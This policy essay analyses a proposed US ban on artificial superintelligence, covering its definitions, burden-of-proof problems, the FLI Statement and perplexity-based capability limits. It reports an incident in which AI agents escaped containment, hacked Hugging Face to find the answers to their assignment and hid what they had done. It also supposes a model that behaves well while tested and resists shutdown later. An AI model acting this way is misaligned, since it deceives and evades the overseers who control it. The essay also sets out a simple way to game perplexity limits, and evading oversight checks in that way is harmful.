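Both versions include a second way to qualify. In the later wording, a system is also superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". This criterion refers to danger, but it depends on what a system can do, not on whether anyone controls it. A perfectly obedient machine that could overthrow a government on its owner's orders would qualify.

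The sponsors described superintelligence differently in interviews. Casar called it "impossible for us to control" and able to defy commands to turn off, according to WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). Sanders spoke of a machine that could "act independently of human control", as quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If the bill had defined superintelligence as uncontrollable, the obedient machine would have been legal. The bill's wording is better than its sponsors' explanations because it also covers people who misuse a machine they fully control.

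### Precursor traits

It would be very hard to prove in court that a system could destroy humanity, because nobody can test it. The bill partly avoids this difficulty by also banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify their own functions. Testers can check for most of these traits before a catastrophe occurs.

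But existing systems also have some of the listed traits. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The sponsors state in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are building now.

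Schlangen accepts that people could disagree about whether AI "greatly" accelerates research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was used in research. Doubling may or may not be enough to count as "greatly", but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Schlangen also objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

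The sponsors had partly answered the main objection before Schlangen made it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. In the press release, he said it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. Sanders and Casar therefore seem to have meant the bill to affect today's leading systems.

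That reply answers the charge that they overreached by accident, but the name is still a problem. Casar cited a poll in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence. Those people may not have realised that a ban under that name could also cover a much weaker model that is good at hacking. The trait of deceiving people could be broader still and, unless the law exempted research, might cover the small models that safety researchers deliberately train to deceive.

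Gary Marcus, who wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, also opposes the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he responds to the version with "match or exceed" and objects that the prohibition would be permanent and apply only to the United States. A narrower definition would not fully meet his objection.

A term that signals danger can also lose that meaning. The day before the sponsors introduced their bill, President Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the new term "sounds much better, it is much better". A statute with its own definition would keep its legal meaning, but if people adopted Trump's usage, a ban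 on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including spam filters.

### Who has to prove control

Suppose a law follows Casar's spoken description and bans any AI that is smarter than people and impossible for them to control. A laboratory trains a model that everyone agrees is smarter than people. In 10,000 tests, its engineers order the model to stop, and it always does. The laboratory says the model is controllable, so the ban doesn't apply. The regulator replies that the model may have recognised the tests and might resist when it has more to lose. They disagree about safety, but in court they would have to argue about whether the model is "superintelligence".

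Here the law fails to cover a machine because its maker claims it is not dangerous, whereas in the exclusion argument the machine was left out because it was dangerous.

If a law bans models that nobody could control, its effect depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose independent experts think there is a 30% chance that nobody could control a particular model. American prosecutors have to prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which we can treat as a probability of 95%, so they would fail and the model would be legal. If the developer instead had to show with 95% confidence that people could control the model, it could show only 70%, and the model would be banned. Whoever bears the burden loses whenever the experts' estimate is between 5% and 95%, as it usually will be for a kind of machine that nobody has built before.

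The burden of proof also affects what companies try to find out. If the government has to prove that a model is uncontrollable, a company has a reason not to check whether its model ignores shutdown commands, because the results could be used to prosecute it. Punishing reckless violations helps somewhat, because a company that ignores obvious warnings can be reckless. But recklessness concerns the company's attitude to the risk, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the model was in fact beyond control. If the company bears the burden, it has to run tests, although it may choose easy ones.

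An honest claim of control can also be wrong. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders mentioned when he announced the bill. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's staff had presumably believed the agents were contained.

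Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to submit to testing but not to pass, so they would not have to prove that they could control a system before releasing it. The Sanders–Casar bill puts more of the burden on developers. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before deploying it to the public. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the threshold for the pause as 10^25 calculations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's figure. A company that trained a model above that threshold could not escape the pause by claiming that the model was under control. But in a criminal case about the ban itself, the government would presumably still have the burden of proof.

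Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill shows how a reference to human control can weaken even a narrow ban. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. If the statute used those words, a company might have an employee click to approve every change, then argue that the changes had human input. Khanna also wants criminal penalties for developers who disable kill switches. These penalties are easier to enforce, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone disabled the switch, not that the system was uncontrollable.

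### Control as a condition for lifting a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson, according to *Superintelligence ban*. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

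The Statement uses "superintelligence" in the usual sense, which depends on a machine's capability and not on whether anyone controls it. Safety and control are conditions for lifting the prohibition. A laboratory that claimed to control its model would still be subject to the prohibition and would have to persuade other scientists before proceeding. The burden of proof thus falls on the people who want to build the machine, who also know most about it.

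The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the Statement's demand in a March draft of a different bill, which would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter than the Statement because it lacks the Statement's condition for ending the ban. Landes explains that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. Someone who shares Marcus's objection to a permanent ban might therefore find the Statement more acceptable.

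Its conditions would still be hard to apply. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many of them may dissent. Yampolskiy, who thinks full control of a superintelligence is impossible, might never join the consensus. The evidence would also have to come from weaker machines, since nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence, and a method that controls a weak machine may fail on a much stronger one. These difficulties would tend to keep the prohibition in place, which supporters would regard as caution and opponents might call a permanent ban in effect.

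### Limits measured by perplexity

A series of smaller limits would let people learn from each machine before building a more capable one. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As in the Statement, the restriction covers systems based on their capability, and safety is the condition for going further.

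OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words.

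With this measure, two testers using the same model and the same text should get the same number, even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous. They also don't have to choose and weight a long list of human abilities.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

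The first and last objections are closely connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or carrying out long plans without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to keep making its model more powerful without ever crossing the limit. If Russell is right about the danger of machines that optimise fixed objectives, the limit might even encourage a riskier kind of training.

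A company could game the limit very simply. Suppose its model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 on average, so that its perplexity is 4, and the minimum allowed is 6. The company could add a step that halves the probability of the most likely words and spreads the difference over unlikely ones. The reported perplexity would rise to about 8, although the model would be as capable as before and the company could remove the step at any time. Rules could require companies to submit the unaltered model, but inspectors would then have to check that they did.

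Kaplan objects mainly to perplexity, not to setting limits by capability. Companies could use a wider set of tests, including tests of hacking, biology and AI research. They would then have to agree on which tests matter and how much, the problem that perplexity seemed to avoid. But an inspector with access to the model could at least repeat those tests, while she would have no similar way to check a developer's promise that people will always be able to switch the model off.
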